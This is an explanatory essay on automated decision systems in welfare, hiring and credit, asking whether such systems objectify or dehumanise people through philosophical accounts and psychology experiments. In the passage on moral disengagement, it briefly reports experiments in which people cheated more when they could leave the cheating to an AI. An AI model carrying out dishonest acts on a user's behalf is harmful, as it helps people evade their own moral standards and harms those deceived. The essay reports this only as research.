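# Dehumanisation and automated decisions: whether machines that decide about people can respect them

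## How a computer comes to decide about a person

An automated decision system is software that uses data about a person to make a decision about them, or to produce a score that largely determines that decision. Public agencies use such systems to judge claims for pensions, housing help and unemployment benefits. Banks use them to grant credit and set interest rates, and employers use them to sort job applications. The delegator is the person or institution that hands the decision to the machine, and the decision subject is the person the decision is about.

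*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, distinguishes fully automatic decisions, which software makes alone, from partly automatic ones, as when a bank employee consults a computer's credit assessment before approving a loan. The distinction is not always clear, because an employee who lacks the time, skill or context to judge a case may accept whatever the computer recommends.

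A common complaint about these systems is that they treat people as objects. Philosophers and psychologists call this objectification, which is treating a person as a thing, or dehumanisation, which is seeing or treating someone as less than fully human.

The worry about impersonal decisions is older than the computer. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) described modern administration as a machine for deciding about people impersonally. His account appeared in *Economy and Society*, which his wife Marianne Weber published in 1921/22. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, summarise its core as a hierarchical, professional, rule-bound and impersonal body of officials, who work, in Weber's phrase, "without regard for persons". In *Bureaucracy*, Weber even holds that this kind of administration comes closer to perfection the more it is "dehumanized", meaning the more completely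 it excludes love, hatred and all other incalculable feelings from official business.

He did not mean this only as an accusation, since an official who disregards persons also disregards rank and family connections. Weber traced the demand for rule-bound administration to "equality before the law" and to a horror of privilege. But he thought that this formal equality did little for people without property, and that public feeling about a particular case would always conflict with the dispassionate application of rules. He also recorded an image that lawyers of his day angrily rejected, of the judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and delivers a verdict with reasons at the bottom.

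### From person to record to action

An automated decision starts from a record, whose fixed fields are filled in from a form, a questionnaire or a history of payments and visits. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) uses the records of 471 clients of an organisation that helps homeless people. The fields included age range, gender, race, the date when outreach workers first saw the client, and whether the contact began with a call to a city or emergency number. The workers also wrote a note after every meeting. These notes held the richest information about each client, but there were far too many for anyone to use as data.

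The prediction is based on features, which are numbers and categories taken from the record. Years of notes may be reduced to a yes or no under "has refused services". At this step people become interchangeable in a precise sense, and *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) gives the mathematics. Let *q* be the share of people with a particular set of features to whom the predicted event happens. The best prediction for any one of them depends only on *q*. Two claimants with the same features get the same score, however different their lives, because the score is an estimate about the group they share. Adding features makes the groups smaller but doesn't change this.

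Some systems compute the score by a rule that people wrote down. More than a thousand communities in North America have used one such system, the VI-SPDAT, which is a set of questionnaires for homeless people. A fixed rubric turns the answers into a point total. The version for single adults has 35 questions, and the total helps decide who gets scarce housing first (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025, *Street-Level AI*).

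In other systems the formula comes from past cases. Developers collect old records with known outcomes, called training data, and a program searches for the formula that would have predicted those outcomes best. The agency then applies it to new people, assuming that the future will resemble the past.

Somebody has to choose which outcome to predict, and the choice matters a great deal. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that wants software to find good employees and defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. Poorer people who live far from the city centre will score badly, even if they outperform their colleagues at work. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

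Zhang and Coston study a subtler mistake. A child-protection agency wants to know how likely a child is to come to harm if the agency does nothing, but its records show what happened after officials had decided whether to step in. Children whom the services helped therefore look safe in the data. A model trained on that data will rate similar children as low-risk and so steer help away from the families for whom it works. The agency needs E(Y₀ | X), the expected outcome without intervention for someone with features X, but a carelessly trained model estimates E(Y | X), the expected outcome under whatever officials did in the past. One remedy is to train only on cases in which nobody intervened, which works if the features capture everything that influenced both the officials' decision and the outcome.

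Analysts now often leave such work to language models, AI systems that are trained on text and answer, reason and act through language. Zhang and Coston asked eleven of them to write scoring programs of this kind. Without a hint about the problem, the five newest models dealt with it in 23% of their child-welfare answers and 2% of their healthcare answers. When the request spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99 to 100% of answers across the study dealt with it. The models can therefore handle the problem, but an analyst usually has to know to ask for it.

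A score has no effect until someone attaches an action to it, usually by setting a threshold. For example, an agency might send claims that score above the threshold to an investigator and pay the rest. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) lists several ways to set the threshold, one of which weighs the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that a claimant is ineligible, a flag is worthwhile when *p* times the harm of a miss exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of a false alarm. An agency that considers a miss ten times as harmful as a false alarm should therefore flag everyone whose probability of being ineligible is above one in eleven, or about 9%, which means deliberately flagging people who are probably eligible.

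Many thresholds have no such reasoning behind them. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) finds no explanation for the 1.7% cut-off in the documentation of the standard tool American doctors have used to predict a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer.

### When a language model reads the whole file

A scoring model uses only the features and produces a number. A language model can process the original file, including letters, transcripts and caseworkers' notes, and produce a reasoned document.

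Nevada has built such a system for people who appeal against decisions on their unemployment benefits. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the Google-run tool reviews all the material from the appeal hearing, checks the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which a human referee must sign. Apart from the signature, this is close to Weber's automaton. Officials said the tool would draft a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours for a person, though the human check adds ten to thirty minutes. The contract requires nine in ten of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents, but the agency's director says his staff have fixed these faults. A later opinion column in The Nevada Independent reports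 that the tool is now in use. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), already credited it with cutting decision times by up to 75%, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier article's account of a tool still in testing.

The criteria also take a different form. A scoring model has weights, which an auditor with access can inspect, while a language model is given instructions in ordinary words. One prompt in *Optimal Causal Annotations* (2025) instructs the model to act as an expert analyst and predict a homeless client's most stable housing over the next two years, on a scale from 0 to 3. The prompt mentions obstacles to stability, such as missing documents and frequent refusals of services, but does not specify how much each should count.

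This looseness can help the decision subject. A form may have no box for a claimant to explain that she missed an appointment because she was in hospital, but a file can include that explanation, and it can change the result. There is still little evidence that language models use such material well. Lee and colleagues gave a language model summaries of the outreach workers' notes in addition to the usual fields. When the model had been trained on the task, adding the summaries barely changed its accuracy, from 70.2% to 68.6%, but the average gap between groups in how often it correctly identified each outcome fell from 0.071 to 0.021. The test group had only about 70 people, so the change in accuracy amounts to roughly one client, and a few cases could have changed the gap too. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child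 welfare agency, found that language models could trace the themes of a case through its notes but could not reliably identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases.

Language models are also less consistent than scoring formulas. A formula returns the same score for the same features every time, while a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Pokharel and colleagues had two models each rank homeless households by vulnerability twice, from identical questionnaires. The agreement between a model's two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Both were small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but a delegator would still have to check any model's consistency before relying on it.

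Some systems fall in between. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a British tool that processes the words of benefit claimants' messages but only predicts whether a message indicates a risk of harm, so that staff can answer the urgent ones sooner. Even the most capable system that reads files can use only what someone wrote down about a person, whether that fills ten fields or a thousand pages.

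### An invented example

Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 100 of them are ineligible. A system flags 90 of those 100. It also mistakenly flags 5% of the 9,900 who are eligible, which is 495 people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Eligible | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 people flagged, 495 did nothing wrong. That is about 85%.

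The system does reasonably well by the usual measures. It flags 90% of ineligible claimants and only 5% of eligible ones. About 15% of the people it flags are ineligible, compared with 1% of claimants drawn at random. Most of its flags are still wrong because eligible claimants outnumber ineligible ones by 99 to 1, so 5% of the eligible group is more people than 90% of the ineligible group. If 1,000 of the 10,000 claimants were ineligible and both rates stayed the same, the system would flag 900 of them and 450 eligible people, and only a third of the flags would be wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a system that never flagged anybody would be right about 99% of claimants, while this one is right about 95%.

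How much the 495 have to complain about depends on what happens after a flag. In Britain, new claimants of Universal Credit, a state benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and a trained model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the public record of this tool, states that high-risk requests go to an employee who decides whether to pay. The employee does not see the score or learn that a model made the referral, and some of the cases are controls. The department concludes that there is no automated decision-making. That is fair for the payment, but the model selects who must wait for a check.

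The Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that people whom the model flagged and an employee then approved got their money a median of one day later than people whom no check had stopped. It also reports that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as effectively as a random sample. It does not give the share of flags that turn out to be right, so an outsider cannot work out the British counterpart of the 85%, but it does give ratios between groups. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, and a flag on them was only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. The department says it will retrain the model.

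Psychologists often express a difference between two groups as an effect size called Cohen's *d*, the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out individual scores are. A *d* of 0 means no difference and, by a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For outcomes that either happen or do not, they often use an odds ratio, the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other, where 1 means no difference. In the table above, the odds of a flag are 90 to 10 for ineligible claimants and 495 to 9,405 for eligible ones. This gives an odds ratio of 171, even though ineligible claimants are only 18 times as likely to be flagged.

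### Three places to look

Suppose the flag has stopped payments to one of the 495, and she has been asked by letter to prove her case. If anything dehumanising has happened, it might be in the machine, in the people who build and use it, or in what she has to go through.

One objection to automated decisions is that the machine treats a person as a set of features, the same as anyone else with those features. The obvious reply is that seeing someone as less than human takes a mind, and a formula has no view of the person. This reply is less convincing for language models, which produce sentences about people, sometimes in the tone of a person with opinions.

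The question about the people around the machine is one of ordinary psychology. The developer saw rows in a table, the manager who set the threshold saw an error rate, and the official who sent the letter saw a name on a list. None of them met the woman whose money was stopped. Perhaps that made it easier to stop, or perhaps they would have done the same face to face. Experiments can help to tell which.

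Her treatment is also a separate matter, because it can be degrading even when nobody thinks ill of her. She may or may not reach someone who can correct the mistake, and the correction may take a day or, as in several national welfare scandals, years. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) report in *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* that an error in Michigan's benefits system shut Marie Noon, a former bank manager, out of public health insurance in 2025, although she was eligible. It took her months to get the refusal reversed, and several times she wanted to give up.

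## What counts as objectifying or dehumanising someone

Michigan's benefits system wrongly kept Marie Noon out of health insurance for months. Whether the system dehumanised her depends partly on what "dehumanise" means. Writers disagree about that and about what "objectify" means. Many of them start from Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), the German philosopher who held that it is wrong to treat a person as a mere tool.

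### Kant on using people

In his Formula of Humanity (1785), Kant tells us to treat the humanity in any person, ourselves included, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Humanity here means the capacity to set goals for oneself and pursue them rationally. The formula does not forbid using people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out that waiters use customers to get tips and customers use waiters to get food, usually without either wronging the other.

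On one definition, a person uses someone when she deliberately does something to or with him for an end of her own, and intends his presence or participation to help. A passenger uses a bus driver in this sense. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a falling child does not use the spectator, who was only in the way.

It is harder to say when use becomes mere use. Kant's example is a borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan. The lender cannot agree to what the borrower is doing, because he does not know what it is. This suggests a test of consent, by which use is mere use if the other person has no chance to stop it by refusing. By this test, the borrower and a mugger merely use others, but so does a passer-by who resuscitates an unconscious jogger. By another test, use is mere use if the other person could not rationally share the user's immediate aim. The jogger could share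 the passer-by's aim, but a healthy patient could not share the aim of a surgeon who wants to kill him for his organs, unless he were willing to give up all his other plans. However, this test seems to imply that a competitor who plays fairly to win a title merely uses her rival, since the rival cannot share that aim.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit took "merely" literally. On his reading, we treat someone merely as a means if we use her and regard her as a tool whose well-being and moral claims we ignore. He imagined a gangster who thinks of a barista this way but buys his coffee like anyone else. The gangster's attitude is vile, but he seems to do nothing wrong in buying the coffee.

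The idea of using a person fits automated decisions awkwardly. A scoring system uses information about a person, and whether that counts as using the person is an open question. An agency that turns down a claimant may have no use for her, which makes her more like the spectator than the bus driver. The other half of Kant's formula covers her better. Kant thought a person could wrong someone through contempt, without using them, by failing to treat them as an end.

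### Nussbaum's seven features

Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, listed seven ways of treating a person as a thing, and use is only one of them:

- *Instrumentality*: treating the person as a tool for one's own purposes.
- *Denial of autonomy*: treating the person as lacking self-determination.
- *Inertness*: treating the person as lacking agency, and perhaps activity as well.
- *Fungibility*: treating the person as interchangeable with other people or with things.
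- *Violability*: treating the person as something without boundaries, which one may break into or break up.
- *Ownership*: treating the person as property, to buy or sell.
- *Denial of subjectivity*: treating the person as something whose experiences and feelings, if any, one may ignore.

Even an ordinary object can have some of these features without the others. A ballpoint pen is a tool, and any other pen can replace it. A Monet painting has an owner, as the pen does, but nothing can replace it. A word processor is a good tool because it is not inert.

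Nussbaum first said that none of the seven forms of objectification implies any other, but she then found closer ties between them. Treating someone as autonomous seems to rule out treating them as a mere tool, as inert, as property or as something whose feelings do not count. But one can treat people as autonomous and still regard them as interchangeable with each other, and possibly as violable.

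Other ties are psychological. A slave owner can still think about a slave's pleasure and pain, but Nussbaum argued that once he treats a person as a tool, he easily stops asking what that person feels or wants. Marx's factory workers are objectified in a different combination of ways. Their employer treats them as tools and as interchangeable, sometimes even with machines, but not as inert, because he pays for their activity.

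Martha Nussbaum called objectification a loose "cluster-term". People sometimes use the word when only one feature is present, though more often several occur together. She also thought the features could be harmless in the right setting. For example, a woman may use her lover's stomach as a pillow if he does not mind and she generally treats him as more than a pillow.

*Feminist Perspectives on Objectification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists three features that the philosopher Rae Langton later added to the original seven. Reduction to body means identifying a person with their body or its parts, reduction to appearance means treating them mainly in terms of how they look, and silencing means treating them as if they could not speak. Langton and Nussbaum were writing mainly about how men treat women, but the term "silencing" also fits an official form with no space for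 an explanation.

Lina Papadaki objects that far too much counts as objectification under the seven-part list. Anyone who takes a taxi uses the driver to get somewhere, so if one feature is enough, nearly everybody objectifies other people every day. Raja Halwani would narrow the term to behaviour, leaving out how people see each other. Nussbaum can reply to Papadaki that "context is everything". The reply is fair, but it means that the list does not identify the wrong on its own, because the wrong also depends in large part on consent, equality and respect.

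### Seeing people as less than human

Psychologists have mostly studied dehumanisation as a way of seeing people. In a 2006 review, the psychologist Nick Haslam divided humanness into two sets of traits. Uniquely human traits, such as culture, refinement and rationality, separate people from animals. Human nature traits, such as warmth, emotional responsiveness and individuality, are central to being a person whether or not animals share them. Someone who denies others the uniquely human traits sees them as coarse, irrational or childlike, which Haslam called animalistic dehumanisation. Someone who denies others the human nature traits sees them as cold, rigid, passive and interchangeable, which he called mechanistic dehumanisation.

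The mechanistic form of dehumanisation is closer to the usual complaint about computers. It overlaps with inertness and fungibility. An official could see claimants this way without disliking any of them.

Around 2000, Jacques-Philippe Leyens and his colleagues described a milder tendency, infrahumanisation. People readily accept that outsiders feel fear, anger or pleasure, emotions they also attribute to animals. They are slower to believe that outsiders feel emotions they consider distinctively human, such as remorse or nostalgia. They may do this without hostility and without noticing.

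Nour Kteily, Emile Bruneau and colleagues introduced the "Ascent of Man" scale in 2015 to measure blatant dehumanisation, the open form. The scale shows a row of silhouettes running from an ape-like ancestor to an upright modern human. Respondents place a group on it with a slider from 0 to 100, and the researchers compare the scores that people give their own group and others. The scale is a direct measure, but only of how far people see a group as animal-like, so an official who thought of claimants as case numbers might still place them at 100.

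*A Metaphysics of Dehumanization* (Killmister, 2024) draws on the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah for a standard objection to defining dehumanisation as a failure to see human capacities in others. Persecutors humiliate and revile their victims, and justify doing so at length, which makes sense only if they know that the victims have intentions, desires and projects. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith avoids the objection by defining dehumanisation as the belief that someone looks human but is subhuman in essence. A persecutor can believe that and still credit the victim with a full mental life.

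### In someone's head or in what happens

Haslam and Smith hold attitude accounts, which define dehumanisation by the state of mind of the person who does it. Mari Mikkola instead holds a treatment account, which defines it by what happens to the victim. She argues that an act dehumanises someone only if it is an indefensible setback to their legitimate human interests and amounts to a moral injury. Some definitions cover both attitudes and treatment. *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’* (Bender, 2024), for example, includes failing to perceive someone as fully human, acts that express or imply that failure, and the experience of being perceived or treated this way.

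The choice of account affects whether an automated system can itself dehumanise someone. On an attitude account, a mindless formula cannot dehumanise anyone, however much damage its errors do, though the people around it can. On a treatment account, a system that stops a woman's money and gives her no way to explain herself may dehumanise her even if every official involved thinks well of her.

Killmister argues for defining dehumanisation by how people are treated. Other people's motives are often impossible to discover, and a torture victim's claim that her torturer dehumanised her should not depend on whether he sincerely thought her subhuman or was callously pursuing a political aim. Accounts based on attitudes are also poorly suited to neglect, which may involve no hostile belief. Both points apply to a large agency, where dozens of people may each handle a small part of one case.

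A broad account of dehumanisation risks including every serious injustice. Killmister makes this complaint about Mikkola's account, which counts an employer's prejudiced refusal to hire a single mother as dehumanisation. Killmister therefore has to explain how dehumanisation differs from other serious injustices, and she does this by treating "human" as a status that people can lose.

### The human as a social status

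Killmister treats "human" as a social status, like being money or prime minister, and distinguishes it from membership of the species *Homo sapiens*. Such a status rests on two kinds of rules that a community collectively accepts. Constitutive rules determine who or what has the status, and deontological rules determine what powers come with it. For example, paper from the mint counts as money, and money can buy things. Modern liberal societies accept that all members of the species except fetuses are human, and that all humans have human rights. They also have customs about how to treat human beings, such as giving them names and marking their deaths.

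Because people maintain this status together, they can also erode it. Killmister uses "dehumanisation" for acts and practices that threaten someone's membership, whether or not they fully exclude that person. She describes three forms.

*Constitutive dehumanisation* challenges the rule about who counts as human. Her example is Donald Trump's remark about asylum seekers, "These aren't people, these are animals". In her view, Trump was pressing for a change in whom the word "human" applies to, not making a claim about biology.

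*Corrosive dehumanisation* means denying people the powers and treatment that go with being human. If this happens regularly, others gradually stop seeing them as members of the group entitled to those things. Her examples include the American government's argument that detainees at Guantánamo Bay had no human rights whatsoever, care-home residents who wait hours for help to reach a toilet, and institutional systems that treat someone "as a number rather than a person". People can be dehumanised in this way without anyone hating them. She attributes the neglect in care homes to privatisation, deregulation and insecure work, and to the indifference or incompetence of those who could fix it.

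*Hermeneutical dehumanisation* occurs when a society's shared idea of what a human can be leaves out some of its members. Birth registries, censuses and welfare departments that require everyone to be either male or female help to maintain such an idea.

A practice is more corrosive when its targets are more vulnerable, when the norm it breaks is more central and, above all, when the offender has more influence. Killmister gives particular weight to people who act in the name of the state, so on her account a national benefits agency can do far more damage than a rude shop assistant.

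A weakness of the account is that it makes human treatment depend partly on a community's current norms. If people got used to impersonal refusals from a computer, such refusals might stop being dehumanising. Killmister could still object wherever a system violated human rights, which she treats as a worldwide minimum, but she would have less to say about a refusal that was lawful, routine and cold. The effects she describes are also hard to measure. One wrongly stopped payment will hardly change whether a society recognises claimants as human, but thousands might if they fell on the same group and drew no protest. She offers her view as a supplement to the others, which seems right.

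### Taking the human out of the process

People who work with hiring software often use "dehumanising" in a plainer sense. Fritts and Cabrera, in *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem*, begin with a 2019 survey of 484 human resources professionals, whose most common ethical worry about hiring algorithms, ahead of bias, was that they would dehumanise recruitment. Fritts and Cabrera think the respondents meant removing humans from a process where their presence had been taken for granted. That is different from regarding people as subhuman, which is always seriously wrong. People don't generally mind when a robot vacuums the floor, so an objection to removing humans from hiring needs an argument.

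Fritts and Cabrera focus on the relationship between employers and applicants. They borrow an idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that Twitter replaces the many subtle reasons people have for talking to each other with a simple count of likes and followers. Nguyen calls such values artificial because someone else supplies them ready-made and because they are much clearer than the values people live by. Fritts and Cabrera think that a hiring algorithm also introduces artificial values, since a programmer supplies its criteria and it weighs them exactly.

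They imagine a ballet dancer who has trained since childhood to audition for the New York City Ballet. While she waits her turn, she learns that the judges are going home and that software will assess film of her dancing instead. She may doubt that she can convey to a machine what she could convey to people. Even if she wins the place, the victory may feel hollow, because her dancing moved nobody and the software only compared thousands of details about her with those of other people.

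Fritts and Cabrera themselves raise the most serious difficulty. The capacity to be moved by someone also makes people open to prejudice. Judges who had recently had a bad experience with someone who looked like the dancer might not be moved by the same performance. Fritts and Cabrera conclude that employers may have to weigh impartiality against the human element case by case.

The example also makes their argument seem stronger than it is, because moving an audience is part of a ballet dancer's job, while an applicant for warehouse work may never have hoped to move anyone. They say the difference is only one of degree, but it could be large. Their two marks of artificial values apply equally well to a computer and to a human clerk with a points rubric, so the argument is an objection to rule-bound selection in general. The marks apply less well to a language model, since its instructions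 may not include any weights.

I would add that the split between removing humans and regarding people as subhuman leaves out a good deal in between.

Fritts and Cabrera quote Smith's list of eight senses in which scholars have used "dehumanisation", including treating people merely as means and denying their individuality. A hiring system could do either without anyone thinking of the applicants as subhuman.

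### Four cases

Counting the features of objectification in a case does little to settle whether someone is being objectified. An anaesthetised patient is inert and can direct nothing while a surgeon cuts her open. A surgeon who took organs from an unwilling patient would make many of the same movements. But the first patient agreed to the operation, it serves her own ends, and the surgeon will stop treating her this way when she wakes up.

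The taxi ride involves instrumentality and fungibility, since the passenger uses the driver and would happily have taken a different one. But the passenger does not merely use the driver, because the driver has agreed to the trip and in turn uses the passenger as a source of income.

A census deliberately treats people as fungible, since each person adds one to the total whatever their rank. It turns people into numbers, but normally nothing happens to any particular person as a result. Treating someone as a number is therefore objectionable only where they have a claim to something more. The census categories can still exclude people, which is Killmister's hermeneutical form of dehumanisation.

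The benefit claimant whose flag stopped her payments is a harder case.

An agency that uses this method treats people as interchangeable, or *fungible*, however kindly it behaves. This need not be an insult, because people can be treated as both fungible and autonomous, and equality before the law, as Weber describes it, requires something similar. It becomes a problem when officials mistake an estimate about a group for a finding about an individual. Fungibility is also a matter of degree, since a language model that reads someone's whole file may find nobody else quite like her.

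*Denial of subjectivity* is the default when a formula decides. Her fear of eviction affects the decision only if somebody has made it a field in the formula or counted it as part of the harm of a false alarm when setting the threshold. The omission is common but avoidable, since an agency can do both.

A fraud score presupposes that a person may be acting, and even scheming, so predicting her conduct from her record need not involve *inertness*. The greater danger is to mistake a pattern for a fixed fact about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sally Haslanger's argument that observers who see a regularity in a group's behaviour and attribute it to the group's nature can overlook how power helped produce it. If an agency investigates one district more than others, it will tend to find more fraud there, and using a model trained on those findings may lead investigators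 back to the same district.

*Denial of autonomy* depends on what the agency lets her do. Nobody asked whether she wanted a score, and refusing one might mean giving up the benefit. If the agency gives her reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal, it treats her as someone who can handle her own case. These measures also prevent the silencing that Langton describes.

Whether a decision involves *instrumentality*, or treating someone as a tool, depends on its purpose. An honest claimant can share the aim of protecting public money from fraud, but not the aim of meeting a savings target by stopping valid claims. The control cases in Britain's check on Universal Credit advances come closer to using claimants merely as tools, since the likely purpose of these cases is to show how well the model works.

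*Violability* would apply if investigators searched her home or bank records without good cause. *Ownership* hardly applies, because even an agency that sold her data would not be selling her.

Of the seven features, only fungibility is inherent in a scoring system. Such a system also denies subjectivity unless someone designs it not to, and the other five features depend on what the agency does. Two agencies could run the same formula on the same claimants. One might keep paying while an official phones to ask what happened, and the other might stop the money and leave letters unanswered. On a treatment account, the second agency can be dehumanising claimants while the first is not.

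## Whether dehumanising people leads to harming them

An agency that stops a woman's money and ignores her letters harms her, whatever its staff think of her. A popular explanation for such treatment is that those responsible have come to see the people they deal with as less than human. This explanation treats dehumanisation, in the attitude sense, as a cause of harm.

In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, Over (2019) sets out two steps in the claim that dehumanising people leads to harming them, in order to attack both. The first is that people see their victims as similar to animals or things, and the second is that this weakens their natural reluctance to hurt a fellow human being. Each step needs its own evidence, because people may look down on a group as coarse and childlike without ever harming it, and may also harm those whose humanity they never doubt.

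### Switching off one's own standards

The second step owes a great deal to the psychologist Albert Bandura (1925–2021). He thought that most people have moral standards and feel guilty when they break them, but that they can stop the guilt from starting. He called this moral disengagement and described eight ways of doing it:

- *Moral justification*: telling oneself that the harm serves a worthy cause.
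- *Euphemistic labelling*: giving the harm a mild name, such as "collateral damage" for dead civilians.
- *Advantageous comparison*: setting the harm beside something worse.
- *Displacement of responsibility*: attributing one's own act to an authority that ordered or allowed it.
- *Diffusion of responsibility*: sharing the act among so many people that nobody feels answerable for it.
- *Distortion of consequences*: ignoring, playing down or disputing the damage.
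- *Dehumanisation*: seeing the victim as lacking human qualities.
- *Attribution of blame*: holding that the victim brought the harm on herself.

People displace responsibility when they attribute their actions to someone above them. An official who stops a payment on a manager's instructions may feel that the manager stopped it. Similarly, volunteers in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments gave what they took to be painful shocks because a scientist told them to. People can also diffuse responsibility among themselves, without a superior. An organisation can divide a job so finely that each task looks harmless, with one person cleaning the data, another setting the threshold and a third posting the letters. A committee can also make a decision that none of its members would call their own. A machine may serve the same purpose as a manager or a committee. In recent experiments, people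 cheated more when they could leave the cheating to an AI.

In 1996 Bandura and three colleagues published a questionnaire to measure moral disengagement. According to the lecture slides *Moral Disengagement*, it has 32 statements, four for each of the eight moves, and people with higher scores also behaved more antisocially. A single underlying tendency could explain the answers to all 32, so it is hard to tell what dehumanisation contributes by itself. One of the statements meant to measure dehumanisation is "Some people deserve to be treated like animals". Someone could agree with that about a murderer without doubting that the murderer has a human mind.

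In 1975, Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson published an experiment that tested two of the moves separately. Seventy-two male students worked in groups of three, supervising a team of decision-makers. The students could punish poor decisions with electric shocks at any of ten levels, though nobody received a shock. Beforehand, some supervisors overheard an assistant describe the decision-makers as perceptive and understanding, some heard that they were rotten and animal-like, and some heard no description. The experimenters also varied responsibility by having some supervisors each set the shock for one person, while others believed that the victim would get the average of three supervisors' choices.

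Supervisors treated the insulted team more than twice as harshly as the praised one. Sharing responsibility also led them to choose stronger shocks, but less so than the insult did. One overheard remark therefore had a large effect, at least in a laboratory. But the remark called the team rotten as well as animal-like, so dislike could explain the harsher shocks just as well.

### Brain responses to despised groups

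The psychologists Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske looked for the first step, the change in perception, in the brain. In a 2006 study, they scanned ten people looking at 48 photographs of members of various social groups, and twelve others looking at pictures of objects. They focused on the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is usually active when people think about other people. It responded to every kind of group except those whom Americans stereotype as both hostile and incompetent, such as homeless people and drug addicts. Photographs of these groups instead produced activity in regions that Harris and Fiske associated with disgust and fear. The objects did not activate the medial prefrontal cortex either, and Harris and Fiske concluded that people may perceive the most despised groups as less than human.

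Ten people is a very small sample. The study also infers from a quiet brain region that people were ignoring someone's mind. Even if the region is always quiet when they do, it may be quiet for other reasons, such as a viewer finding a picture unpleasant and paying less attention to it. Over adds that people often criticise addicts as greedy and lacking in self-control, which are claims about their minds. Nobody in the scanner had a chance to harm or help anyone, so the study did not test whether dehumanising people leads to harming them.

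A later paper, *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026), cites a similar drop in activity among hostile sexist men who looked at sexualised pictures of women, which makes the basic pattern look less like a fluke. The meaning of the drop is still open to dispute.

### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, suspected that researchers had failed to distinguish two reasons for hurting people. In instrumental violence, someone knowingly harms a victim to achieve something else, with no particular wish to hurt them. In moral violence, someone harms a victim because the victim seems to deserve it. A person who wants to punish needs a victim who can understand the punishment and suffer from it, so seeing the victim as mindless would make the punishment pointless.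 Rai and colleagues therefore predicted that dehumanisation would make only instrumental violence easier.

They defined dehumanisation narrowly, as a failure to consider another person's mind, and measured it by asking how capable the victims were of making plans, feeling pain and feeling emotions such as love and anger. This measure contains no insults, so it avoids the problem with Bandura's study, in which a team was described as rotten and animal-like.

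The first two experiments were surveys. In the first, Rai and colleagues asked people whether they approved of sweatshop goods and animal experiments, or of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers. In the second, they asked about drone strikes, which they described to some people as killing Iraqi civilians and to others as killing terrorists. In the third experiment, people imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for two million dollars or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read that the stranger was John, a brown-haired man of 29 who was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure, while others read only that he was "a man".

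The last two experiments reversed the order. People imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for ten dollars or to punish his cruelty, and then rated his mind. In the fifth experiment, the stranger was asleep. The correlations in the table can range from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that people who saw more humanity in the victims tended to approve less of the harm.

| Experiment | Measure | Harm for gain | Harm as punishment |
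|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (187 people) | Correlation, various practices | −0.39 | −0.01 |
| 2 (101 people) | Correlation, drone strikes | −0.34 | 0.11 |
| 3 (363 people) | Willingness to harm, 1 to 7: "a man" / John | 4.64 / 3.90 | 4.04 / 4.13 |
| 4 (352 people) | Humanity of the stranger, 1 to 5: harm imagined / not imagined | 3.91 / 4.46 | 3.98 / 3.78 |
| 5 (362 people) | The same, stranger asleep | 2.99 / 2.85 | 3.60 / 2.98 |

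The pattern fits the prediction well. People were more willing to break the nameless man's thumb than John's for money, but not as punishment. Merely imagining pricking the stranger with a pin for ten dollars also made people see less of a mind in that person, whereas imagining punishing a sleeping man made them see more of a mind in him. Dehumanisation can therefore follow a decision to harm someone as well as contribute to one, and the correlations in the surveys may partly reflect people excusing what they already approved of.

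The third experiment provides the most important evidence, because it is the only one in which the researchers changed how people saw the victim and then measured their willingness to harm. The description of the victim made a modest difference to people's willingness to harm for money, with a Cohen's *d* of about 0.3. The test of whether the description mattered more for money than for punishment gave a *p*-value of 0.086, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. Psychologists usually want less than 5%. All the choices were imaginary, and people earned 25 cents for making them.

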